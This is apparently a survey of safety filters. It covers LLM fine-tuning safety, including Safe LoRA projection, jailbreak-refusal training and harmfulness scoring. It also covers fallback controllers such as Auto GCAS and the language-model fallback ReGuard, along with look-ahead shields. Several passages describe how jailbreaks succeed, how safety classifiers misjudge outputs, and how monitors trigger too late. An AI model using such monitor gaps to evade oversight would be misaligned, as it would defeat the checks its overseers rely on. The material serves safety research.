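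Ponkshe and colleagues tested a procedure that closely matches Safe LoRA's. They trained models on purely harmful data and kept only the part of the update inside a chosen subspace. For Llama-3.2-1B, the full harmful update raised the harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 out of 5. Keeping only the part along the top three quarters of V's directions gave 3.66, while keeping equally many random directions gave about 3.55, so V's directions were no safer than random ones. The overall pattern was the same when they replaced the chat model with one trained only on safe answers, so removing the other effects of chat training from V doesn't solve the problem. They also compared the main directions of harmful, useful and safety updates. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful and safety updates should overlap more than any other pair, but they never did.

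The evidence for a separable subspace comes from training that adds safety, not from filtering other updates. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) taught models to refuse by training them on only 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) paired with safe answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a LoRA update reduced the jailbreak success rate on one test set from 18.3% to 0.5%, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same data stopped nearly every jailbreak but reduced the MMLU score to 9.3%.

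Mou and colleagues explain this by the angle between the safety update and the main directions of the original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full training. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions have a typical similarity of about 0.02, so we would expect a low value by default. The low value shows that the LoRA update has little overlap with the strongest directions of the original weights, but not that safety has its own separate region. Their comparison with other subjects is more informative, since LoRA updates for finance and code had higher similarity and did more damage to general performance.

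Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, got similar results on three models trained to reason at length before answering. A rank-1 update, the same form as the single-fact edit, was enough to make a 14-billion-parameter model refuse harmful requests while keeping most of its reasoning ability. They also prove that, in a simplified linear model, unnecessary rank does less damage when the old ability is spread over many dimensions. The proof assumes that the old and new tasks use perpendicular inputs, so it can't settle whether safety is separate from the model's other abilities. When they repeated the training on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, LoRA did not give a good trade-off.

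These findings are compatible. Training can often find a small update that adds refusals with few side effects. Projection methods depend on a stronger claim, which doesn't follow from this: that subtracting two checkpoints reveals which part of someone else's update is harmful.

### Reading safety scores against capability

The subspace is a poor guide, yet methods based on it reduce harmful answers in many tests. This may be partly because they undo some of the fine-tuning and partly because of how the tests measure safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that a safety score means little unless we also know what the model can still do. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks, then asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered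 a harmful request with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

This can make a correction look better than it is. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B had a harmfulness rate of 49%, which Safe LoRA reduced to 4%. Safe LoRA also made the answers more coherent, so some of that improvement probably reflects fewer misjudged letters. Tests that count every reply without a refusal as a successful attack have the same weakness. Results also depend on the choice of questions. Llama-3.1-8B was safer after training on GSM8K when tested on one set of questions, but less safe when tested on another.

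Vishnubhotla and colleagues then compared versions of Safe LoRA chosen for accuracy or for safety. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the most accurate version reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and accuracy from 68.5% to 67.8%. The safest version reduced harmful answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. With Qwen-3-8B on GSM8K, the most accurate version improved both measures. On a set of harder science questions, both versions made the same model less accurate and more harmful.

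### Large weight changes with small effects

An edit changes a layer's output for an input x by ΔW x, so its effect depends on its direction as well as its size. In the 2×2 example, the edit removes (3, 4) completely but has no effect on (4, −3), and doubling it wouldn't change that. A small edit can also have a large effect. If a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply, a small shift at the first token may be enough to change the answer, because the rest follows from that token.

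Mou and colleagues found that their LoRA safety update changed the weights more than full training did in most layers. They also ran 400 harmless and jailbreak instructions through the models and compared the hidden states at the last token with those of the original model. LoRA shifted the hidden states less than full training did on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks. Selecting the model with the smaller weight change would have meant selecting the fully trained one, which lost most of its general knowledge.

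Djuhera and colleagues found the same problem when they tried using Euclidean distance to choose which layers to correct. On Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy was 42.1% with Euclidean distance, compared with 78.5% with cosine similarity, and harmful answers were about twice as common (17.4% instead of 8.8%). The distance test flagged layers that had changed a lot because they had learned the task.

Weighting an edit by typical inputs, as ROME does, makes weight distance a better measure of the change in behaviour, but only within one layer. A more direct measure would compare the model's outputs before and after the update, for instance by their average KL divergence over a set of prompts. That requires choosing prompts and running the model on them. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA avoid both steps by using only the weights.

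## The case for switching to a trusted fallback

Every correction so far has tried to stay close to the proposed action. Many engineers who build safety-critical systems think that when safety is in doubt, a filter should hand over to a simple, verified controller rather than search for the nearest action that only just passes. Staying close to a proposal that would cause a crash has little value.

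The main argument for a fallback is that it is easier to prove safe, because engineers can check its one or few manoeuvres in advance, whereas a projection can produce endlessly many corrected actions. Hobbs and colleagues add that predefined manoeuvres need less computing power on board and that people find them easier to understand and trust. The standards organisation ASTM built its first standard for safety filters in unmanned aircraft around this design.

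### Rare interventions and small ones

A filter that rarely intervenes may still make large corrections. In the earlier example, a car approaches a wall at 5 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². The barrier filter with α = 0.5 began to slow it 10 m from the wall, with 2.5 m/s² of braking. A least restrictive filter does nothing until the car is 3.1 m away, which is its stopping distance, and then brakes at the full 4 m/s². A driver who meant to turn off at 5 m would never notice the least restrictive filter. But if the driver keeps going, any filter that waits until 3.1 m must brake fully, because weaker braking would not stop the car in time.

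Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that lands a civil aircraft by itself, is an extreme case of switching to a fallback. It almost never interferes, but when it does, it takes over the rest of the flight. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation.

### The Simplex architecture

Most fallback systems follow a design called the Simplex architecture. It has a primary controller that nobody has fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor that watches for danger, and decision logic that chooses which controller's output to use. In the simplest algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give, the filter repeats three steps:

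1. It predicts the next state if the proposal goes ahead.
2. It checks whether that state is in a set that the system never leaves under the backup controller.
3. If so, it passes the proposal. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller's action.

The safety proof holds for any proposer. An accepted proposal leads to another state in the set, and so does the backup action, so a system that starts in the set stays there.

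Often nobody has a formula for the safe set. The filter can then simulate the proposed action followed by the backup controller, and check that the path breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe. The rollout filter of Oh and colleagues did this. The safe state could be a standstill for a car, circling for an aeroplane, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. If the backup controller fails to find a safe path at some step, the system can follow the last path that passed the check.

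A filter like this intervenes earlier than necessary if its backup manoeuvre is a weak one. Reachability analysis removes this limitation by computing the best possible escape from every state. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the standard version. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative inside the failure set. The value function is

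V(x) = max over controls of min over time t of l(x(t)),

where disturbances such as wind act as harmfully as possible. V(x) is therefore the closest the system would come to failure if it did its best from now on. The filter passes every proposal while V(x) is positive. When V(x) reaches zero, it switches to the control that does most to raise V. For the car, V is d − s²/(2B), the same function as the barrier built from full braking. If the model is right, no safe filter could wait longer.

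### Chattering and late activation

The control that raises V the most usually pushes the motors or brakes to their limits. The system quickly moves away from the boundary, the proposer regains control and steers back toward it, and the filter switches again. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out machinery and jolt passengers. One remedy is to latch the fallback, keeping it in control until a separate release condition holds.

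Borquez and colleagues instead find every control that preserves safety in the current state, then project the proposal onto that set or part of it. In their framework, an ordinary switch is also a projection onto a set containing only the fallback's action. A designer can therefore intervene late and still make the smallest correction available at that point, although for the car at 3.1 m that correction is the same as switching to the fallback.

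The switching rule also assumes the filter can act at the exact moment V reaches zero, but real controllers update at intervals. Suppose the car's filter checks every 0.1 seconds and finds the car 3.2 m from the wall. V is still slightly positive, so the filter passes the driver's command. By the next check the car is at 2.7 m, and even with full braking it hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

Designers often deal with this by triggering the filter a little early, at a distance found by trial and error. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) calculates the distance instead. The method expands the unsafe set to include every state from which the system could enter the original set within one update interval, assuming the proposer and disturbances both push towards danger. If the driver can accelerate at 4 m/s², the car's trigger distance increases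 from 3.1 m to about 4.2 m.

Borquez tested this on a simulated robot that moved at a fixed speed among four round obstacles. The robot's primary controller ignored the obstacles. The table shows how many of 100 runs were safe.

| Time between updates | Original boundary | Expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The paper includes a proof that the expanded boundary guarantees safety, but the proof assumes that the fallback can keep the robot safe once it takes over, which is true only if the fallback can adjust its steering continuously. Between 14 and 33 runs still failed, and Borquez acknowledges that the method gives no guarantee in practice. Oddly, slower updates gave better results. Borquez says this is probably because a longer interval produces a larger expansion, which also worked as a margin because the primary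 controller was never as harmful as the worst case.

The Simplex algorithm above avoids late activation in another way, by predicting the result of each proposal before accepting it. This works as long as the prediction is accurate for the whole interval.

### Auto GCAS

The best-known fallback in service is Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for fighter jets. It uses GPS and a stored terrain map to predict the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery now. When that path comes within a set buffer of the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control to the pilot once the jet will clear the terrain. The F-16 version uses this same manoeuvre in every situation.

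In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, could only call "recover" over the radio, Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*. Auto GCAS pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system. It has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the latest official count, in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

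The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and only their third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon turn off a system that interrupted them. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From their responses, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

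A recovery that starts that late has to be forceful. In a 45-degree dive at a constant 200 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up loses about 290 metres of height, while a 3 g pull-up loses about 560. The gentler manoeuvre would have to begin about two seconds earlier, before many alert pilots would pull up themselves. The designers therefore accepted a large correction to keep false alarms rare. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

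The opposite choice makes sense for other machines. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an elevator door should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a false alarm does very little harm.

### Blending the pilot with the fallback

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a compromise on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their filter, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

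u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest safety margin that would occur if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β sets how quickly the backup takes over. The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. At the boundary h is zero, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose β = 1, the pilot asks for 3 g and the backup turn needs 1.5 g. The filter then commands about 2.8 g when h is 2, and 2.1 g when h is 0.5.

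Guardrails is neither a projection nor a pure switch. It begins to act before it must, and λ depends on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's command, so near the boundary it changes safe commands as well as unsafe ones. The benefit is that it takes over gradually and avoids the heavy computation that a projection based on the same simulated manoeuvre would need.

In five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests, including some in which pilots tried to exceed the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept some control throughout. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a forbidden area while the filter, which by then had almost full control, held the jet parallel to the area's edge.

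The tests also showed some drawbacks. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A steeper blend would reduce the bouncing but take more control from the pilot. Singletary and colleagues also found that the filter began to act relatively far above the floor.

The only reported violations were in load factor, the g-force on the aircraft, which had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. The filter enforced this limit by projection instead of through the blend, replacing any command outside the range with the nearest permitted value. The measured load factor overshot the limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave less simply than the model. A small margin on the command could have prevented this.

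### Refusal as a fallback for language models

A language model that refuses a request is also using a fallback. Refusing is usually safe in a chat, but Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that it may not be when the model acts in the world. If a model is steering a car towards an obstacle and a filter blocks its output, the car keeps moving.

Their alternative, ReGuard, is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. For each proposed action, it estimates the margin by which the system would avoid failure if the action went ahead and ReGuard then did its best to recover. ReGuard allows the action if the margin is positive and otherwise substitutes its own. This is the least restrictive switching rule, applied to text instead of physical measurements.

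In the main experiment, a language model read descriptions of a road and steered a simulated car that could not brake. When ReGuard's recovery policy did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a similar policy given the car's exact position. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 39.5%.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other language models. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard they had retrained to recognise actions that lead straight to a collision. Blocking those actions gave the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as the filter intervened. It did not raise the share of runs that reached the goal. ReGuard raised that share more than any other method in the comparison.

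A good fallback only helps if the monitor allows it enough time to work. One recovery policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it did all the driving, a higher rate than ReGuard's. It barely helped when combined with the Llama Guard monitor, because the monitor predicted only one step ahead and often triggered when a collision was already unavoidable.

The shopping experiment shows the same problem in a task without physics. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. In one example, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unprotected Llama model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the third removal, the lowest total it could still reach was $50.99, so it could no longer meet the budget even with two removals left. ReGuard brought the total down to $40.94.

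ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and that Llama model succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods reliably, and Pandya and colleagues did not compare ReGuard with blocking in this setting.

ReGuard also lacks the main attraction of Simplex, a verified fallback. When ReGuard's fallback was in control throughout, 18.8% of runs failed. Its monitor detected only 56% of the actions from which the fallback would fail to recover. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, which many agent tasks lack.

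### What a fallback discards and what it assumes

One objection to a fallback is that it discards the whole proposal, including the parts unrelated to the danger. A pilot on a landing approach wants to get close to the ground, and a 5 g pull-up would ruin the landing. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore disabled the system during landings and aerial refuelling.

Supporters reply that a filter discards little if it rarely acts, and that an unconscious pilot's inputs carry no intent worth preserving. This reply is weaker when the proposer needs frequent correction. In another test by Pandya and colleagues, ReGuard gave advice to a language model playing a human driver. It raised the share of successful runs from 45% to 64%, but it intervened at 62% of time steps, largely replacing the proposer.

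Designers can preserve more of the proposer's intent by offering several fallbacks and waiting to switch until only one still works. A related system that prevents mid-air collisions has nine manoeuvres. However, separate fallbacks for separate dangers can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. A single system that considers all the dangers together can avoid such conflicts, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

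A fallback is also safe only if its model is right. If the navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system monitors its sensors and does not act if one it needs has failed. Supporters answer that a single manoeuvre is at least easy to test. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 550 recoveries. A rate near that limit would be far too high for a system in constant use, but it may be acceptable for one that acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain.

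Testing the fallback manoeuvre doesn't correct an error in the estimated safe set. A least restrictive filter starts the fallback only when the system reaches the estimated boundary, which is too late if that boundary is too close to the danger. In the earlier example, the car whose brakes were 10% weaker than its model assumed would hit the wall at the same speed under fallback or projection. The methods differ more when the error is small enough for the system to survive, because a latched fallback then moves the system away from the boundary, while projection can hold it there for as long as the proposer keeps proposing actions that would cross it.

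## The case for judging a correction by its later effects

Minimal correction replaces an unsafe proposed action with the closest safe one. Closeness at a single moment matters to a designer only as a means to having the system do its job well over the whole run, or at least having the filter interfere as little as possible in total. The smallest correction now can lead to larger ones later, even if the filter knows the safe set exactly.

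Suppose a drone is flying straight at a pillar and has to be 4 metres to one side of its present line in two seconds. Its controller keeps sending commands to fly straight. That is still safe during the first second, because the drone could move 4 metres sideways in the next one. A minimal filter therefore does nothing in the first second and has to make the whole correction in the next. If the penalty for a correction is its square, waiting gives a penalty of 16, while correcting by 2 metres in each second gives 4 + 4 = 8.

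This advantage depends on squaring the size of each correction. With plain distance, both plans would total 4, and if we counted interventions, waiting would be better, with one instead of two. Squaring makes sense when one violent swerve is worse than several gentle ones. Waiting can also make the required correction larger. To pass 4 metres to one side, the drone can turn by about 11 degrees from 20 metres away, but needs about 27 degrees from 8 metres away. Masking in text generation has a similar weakness, since making the smallest change at each token can add up to an unnecessarily large change over whole texts.

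### Counting the corrections still to come

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, designed a filter that takes future corrections into account. They assume that the proposer is a fixed controller, so that its proposal u depends only on the state. The cost-to-go J(x) is then the smallest total of squared corrections, from state x onwards, that satisfies the barrier condition at every step. If the filter applies the action v and the system moves to state x′, then

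J(x′) − J(x) + ||v − u||² ≥ 0,

and the left side is zero only for the best actions. This is a form of the Bellman equation, and the left side, called the residual, is the extra cost of choosing v. In the drone example, J is 8 at the start. Flying straight costs nothing now but raises J to 16, so its residual is 16 − 8 + 0 = 8. Moving 2 metres costs 4 and reduces J to 4, so its residual is 4 − 8 + 4 = 0.

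Computing J exactly is usually too hard, so a neural network supplies an estimate Ĵ. At each step, the filter minimises

½||v − u||² + ½λδ²

over v and δ ≥ 0, subject to the barrier condition and to

Ĵ(x′) − Ĵ(x) + ||v − u||² ≤ η + δ.

Here η is a tolerance, and δ is a slack variable that lets the filter exceed the tolerance, with a penalty set by λ. With a perfect estimate of J and the paper's experimental values of λ = 20 and η = 0, the filter would move our drone about 1.78 metres in the first second and 2.22 in the next. The squares of these distances would sum to 8.1, close to the minimum of 8.

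Safety does not depend on the network because the barrier condition has no slack. Since δ has no upper limit, the learned condition can never rule out every safe action. The program therefore has a solution whenever the ordinary barrier program does, and each solution satisfies the barrier condition. A bad estimate can only cause unnecessary or badly timed corrections. If Ĵ were zero everywhere, the filter would simply make the smallest one-step correction. (The usual assumptions about the model and the barrier function still apply.)

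Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor whose controller headed for a goal and ignored two spherical obstacles. They trained the network on 7,619 costs calculated by an offline solver, then ran each method from 100 new starting points. One of these methods was a predictive filter that plans 15 steps ahead at every step.

| Filter | Mean total of squared corrections | Mean computing time per step |
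|---|---|---|
| Smallest one-step correction | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

Every run was safe and reached the goal. The learned filter needed less total correction than the one-step filter from each of the 100 starting points. Two more networks, trained from different random initial weights, reduced the total correction by nearly the same amount, 50.6% and 49.2%.

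In one run that the paper describes in detail, the controller's first command was safe, so the one-step filter passed it. The learned filter changed it slightly, which added 0.72 to its total correction, but that total was only 93.6 by the end of the run, compared with 218.0 for the one-step filter. The largest single correction fell only from about 3.7 to 3.3 m/s², so most of the reduction came from less correction at other times. The smallest distance to an obstacle also rose from 6 to 22 centimetres. That would help if an obstacle were slightly larger than the model assumed, but the filter isn't designed to increase this distance and might not do so in another task.

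The paper also proves that the total cost is at most the lowest possible cost plus 2ε + Nη plus the sum of the slacks, where ε is the largest error in Ĵ and N is the number of steps. This doesn't guarantee that the filter will beat the one-step rule, because the slacks aren't known until the run is over and their sum may grow with its length. A check after the run, using a related bound, proved an improvement in 299 of the 300 combinations of network and starting point.

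The obstacles and the controller were the same in training and testing. If either changed, the network would probably need new training data, because its predictions are specific to that controller and those obstacles. A one-step filter, by contrast, can handle a new controller without any change.

### Choosing the safe action by its value

Total correction is still only a substitute for performance, because a small correction can harm the task more than a large one. Reinforcement learning often produces an estimate of Q(x, u), the long-run reward of action u in state x. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) choose the safe action with the highest Q, rather than projecting the action with the highest Q overall onto the safe set. If Q is correct for the safe actions, this gives the best safe policy. Projection gives the same result when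 the original action is already safe, but not in general.

Errors in Q are another reason to distrust the projected action. An agent that learns only from safe actions has no data about unsafe ones, so its Q may be wrong outside the safe set. An unsafe action might then have the highest Q only because of that error, in which case staying close to it would serve no purpose.

But Q can have many local peaks, which makes the best safe action slow to find. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep projection but change the distance. If the proposal is the peak of Q, Q falls away from it roughly as a quadratic, faster in some directions than in others. They use this curvature to weight the distance, so that changes that reduce reward more count for more.

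In the earlier example with two motor commands, the rule is u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 4 and the proposal is (1, 0). Suppose that changing the commands by Δ₁ and Δ₂ reduces the long-run reward by ½(Δ₁² + 16Δ₂²). The filter then minimises that expression instead of Δ₁² + Δ₂².

| Distance | Safe action | Length of the change | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.34 | 11.7 |
| Weighted by curvature | (3.4, 0.3) | 2.42 | 3.6 |

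The weighted correction is almost twice as long but loses less than a third as much reward. Both actions score exactly 4, so changing the distance measure doesn't help with an error in the estimated boundary. It also makes no difference when the action is a single number, such as how hard a car brakes, and the rule simply limits that number.

When Q is exactly quadratic, as here, weighted projection gives the best safe action. Otherwise, Lin and Xu bound the loss, with a larger bound when the curvature changes faster or is learned less accurately. The result also depends on the proposed action being at the peak of Q. For a human pilot or a partly trained policy, Q usually has a slope at the proposed action, which the weighted distance does not take into account.

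In a quadrotor simulation, the weighted filter followed the intended path more closely near obstacles than the Euclidean one did, with similar computing time. The theory guarantees that both filters are equally safe, since their outputs come from the same set. The simulation was less strict because the filters could relax the safety condition through a slack variable.

### Knowing the task but not the obstacles ahead

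A designer can also compute the task's value without the safety rules, then add the rules when the system runs. In *Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems via Approximate HJB*, Alipour Shahraki and Lessard (2026) first compute a function V̂ that approximates the remaining cost of the task without constraints. At each moment, their controller then minimises the present cost plus the rate of change of V̂, subject to hard barrier conditions and input limits. Completing the square shows that this is also a projection, where the proposal is the action that would be best without constraints and the weights come from the cost of control effort.

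Because V̂ contains no safety rules, a designer can change the rules without computing it again. The drawback appeared in simulations of a spacecraft turning to a new direction. When the constraint was a limit on the momentum of its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it, the controller's cost was 3.225, compared with 3.221 for the best plan computed in advance. When the spacecraft also had to keep an instrument at least 15 degrees away from a bright object, the cost was 3.98, compared with 3.38. The best plan began to turn aside before the barrier condition required it. The controller followed its unconstrained policy until the condition forced a change. (Alipour Shahraki and Lessard did not tune the barrier's rates, which might have narrowed the gap.)

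In Autenrieb and colleagues' quadrotor test, this method reduced the total correction by only 5.8%. The comparison favours their own filter, because this method optimises task performance rather than closeness to a given controller. But both tests suggest that information about future constraints is what is missing.

*Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026) accounts for a correction's later effects by deriving the filter from a long-run control problem that already contains a barrier term. Alipour Shahraki and Lessard point out a drawback of methods of this kind, which is that the value function generally has to be recomputed when the safe set changes.

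### Working backwards from a filter to its long-run goal

A theorist can start with a filter and ask which long-run cost it minimises, instead of choosing a cost and looking for the best filter. A filter is called inverse optimal if it minimises a meaningful long-run cost. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, found that the standard barrier filter is not inverse optimal and is optimal only "in a myopic sense", at each state separately. Multiplying every correction by two or more makes the filter optimal for a long-run objective that rewards distance from the boundary and penalises departures from the proposal.

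The vehicle approaching a wall illustrates the effect of doubling the correction. With α = 0.5 and a driver who asks for 5 m/s, the standard filter allows 3 m/s at a distance of 6 metres, a correction of 2 m/s. The doubled filter subtracts 4 m/s instead and allows only 1 m/s. If the driver keeps asking for 5 m/s, the standard filter lets the vehicle creep closer and closer to the wall, while the doubled filter brings it to rest 5 metres away. The driver can get closer only by asking for a lower speed.

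Krstic's objective penalizes a correction by its square divided by how far the proposal violates the barrier condition. The penalty is infinite when the proposal satisfies the condition, so the doubled filter doesn't change those proposals. This objective is mathematically reasonable, but Krstic constructed it to fit the filter, and the same filter is optimal for a family of other objectives. The result therefore doesn't show that a driver would prefer the doubled correction.

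Inverse optimality does not ensure that a filter tolerates imperfect actuators. For stabilising controllers, a similar kind of optimality means that the controller still works if its inputs have a stronger effect than expected. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) gives an example of an inverse optimal barrier filter that becomes unsafe if its inputs are even slightly weaker than intended, and another that cannot tolerate any increase in input strength.

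### Shields that look several steps ahead

For systems with a finite list of outputs, a computer can calculate the later effects of a correction directly. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2020) describes shields that minimise the number of outputs changed now and over the next H steps, averaged over all possible inputs. With H = 0, the shield makes the smallest change at each step.

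One of the test rules concerns two on–off signals, p and q. After a trigger, p must stay on until q comes on, which must happen within five steps. If the controller leaves both signals off while the rule applies, the shield has to turn one of them on. Either choice changes one signal, so the one-step shield ranks them equally and follows a preset order, which picks p. The rule then still applies at the next step. A shield with a horizon of ten steps (H = 10) turns on q instead, so the rule stops applying until the next trigger. With random inputs, the one-step shield changed the output in about one in six steps, and the ten-step shield in about one in seven.

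Most of the benefit came from minimising deviation at all. The best shield that didn't do so changed the output in a quarter of steps. The test signals were random, unlike those of a real controller, so the gain may be larger or smaller in practice.

Planning ahead favours corrections that end the rule's demands, which is harmful if the rule fails to capture what its writers meant. In Pandya and Wakankar's suggested reading of the example, the trigger is a drone entering enemy airspace, p means the drone is invisible, and q means it has reached its target. If q were only a status signal, the far-sighted shield would satisfy the rule by reporting an arrival that hadn't happened.

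Other shields weigh interference against performance. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), a shield for traffic lights is penalized for each command it changes and for poor traffic flow, such as uneven queues. It may therefore override a controller that has broken no rule, for instance when traffic from one direction is unusually heavy. *Fairness Shields* (2024) applies planning over a fixed horizon to classifiers that make decisions about people from different groups. The shields kept every run of that length fair, usually with little loss of usefulness, though the loss grew as the limit on bias became stricter. Because fairness is measured over the whole run, the least disruptive time to change a decision depends on the decisions still to come.

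### The reply from defenders of the one-step rule

Defenders of the one-step rule can accept that closeness is only a substitute for performance and still argue that it is the best one available. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) explicitly uses closeness as a substitute because finding a controller that is both correct and optimal is too hard for the systems it studies. It takes a learned controller as the standard for performance and follows that controller's actions as closely as correctness allows. However, it adds up agreement over a whole path rather than judging each step separately.

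A one-step filter also needs no knowledge of the task. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) treats the controller as a black box, so its shield can protect a system whose controller comes from another company. For a robot in unknown terrain, the shield combines precomputed shields as the robot discovers obstacles, which takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. A cost-to-go trained for one arrangement of obstacles would be harder to transfer to another.

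Speed is a weaker argument for the one-step filter in the quadrotor test. The learned filter took about ten times as long, but its slowest step took 38 milliseconds, and the controller had 150 milliseconds available. The difference would matter more on a machine that has to react faster or on a small onboard computer.

The main defense of the one-step rule is that it leaves safe proposals unchanged. Weighted projection does too, but the learned filter of Autenrieb and colleagues changes some safe commands to avoid larger corrections later. Those changes are unnecessary if the proposer was about to turn away from the unsafe region anyway.

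Suppose the drone's pilot will keep flying straight in the next second with probability c, and will otherwise avoid the pillar without help. If the filter waits, the sum of its squared corrections averages 16c. If it moves the drone 2 metres immediately, it adds 4 to the sum now and another 4 with probability c, so the average is lower than with waiting only if c is above one third. When c is 0.2, the average is 3.2 with waiting and 4.8 with the early correction. Given an accurate value of c, the filter could make a smaller first correction of 4c/(1 + c), or 0.67 metres, and reduce the average to 2.7. A small early correction therefore helps even when c is low, but the improvement is small and depends on predicting the pilot well.

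The case for acting early is strong when the proposer is a fixed autopilot, because the filter can calculate what the autopilot will do next. It is much weaker when the proposer is a fighter pilot who deliberately dives at the ground, intending to pull up.

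## The case for keeping a margin inside the estimated set

Judging a correction by its later effects doesn't help if the filter's estimate of the boundary is wrong. Whichever measure of distance the designer chose, projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the estimated safe set, where a small error in the estimate can leave the corrected proposal unsafe. Supporters of a margin want the filter to move proposals some way inside the edge, at a distance that depends on how wrong the estimate might be.

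### The best margin for a random error

Suppose the options lie along a line on which larger numbers are safer. The filter puts the boundary at 0, but the true boundary is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ. If the filter moves a proposal to m, the result is unsafe when the true boundary is above m, which has probability 1 − Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Plain projection has m = 0 and fails half the time. A margin of σ reduces the failure rate to 16%, and a margin of 2.33σ reduces it to 1%.

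The right margin depends on what it costs. Let each unit of margin cost c, for instance in lost speed, and let a violation cost L. The expected cost is then cm + L(1 − Φ(m/σ)). Moving slightly further in costs c per unit and reduces the expected loss by L/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−m²/(2σ²)) per unit. The best positive margin makes these equal:

m = σ√(2 ln(L/(cσ√(2π)))).

If L is 1,000 times cσ, the best margin is about 3.46σ, and about one correction in 3,700 fails. The expected cost is 3.7cσ, compared with 500cσ for plain projection. Making a violation ten times as costly raises the margin only to 4.07σ, while doubling σ nearly doubles it. A designer can therefore get by with a rough figure for the harm but needs a good one for the error. (If large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, the margin has to be larger.)

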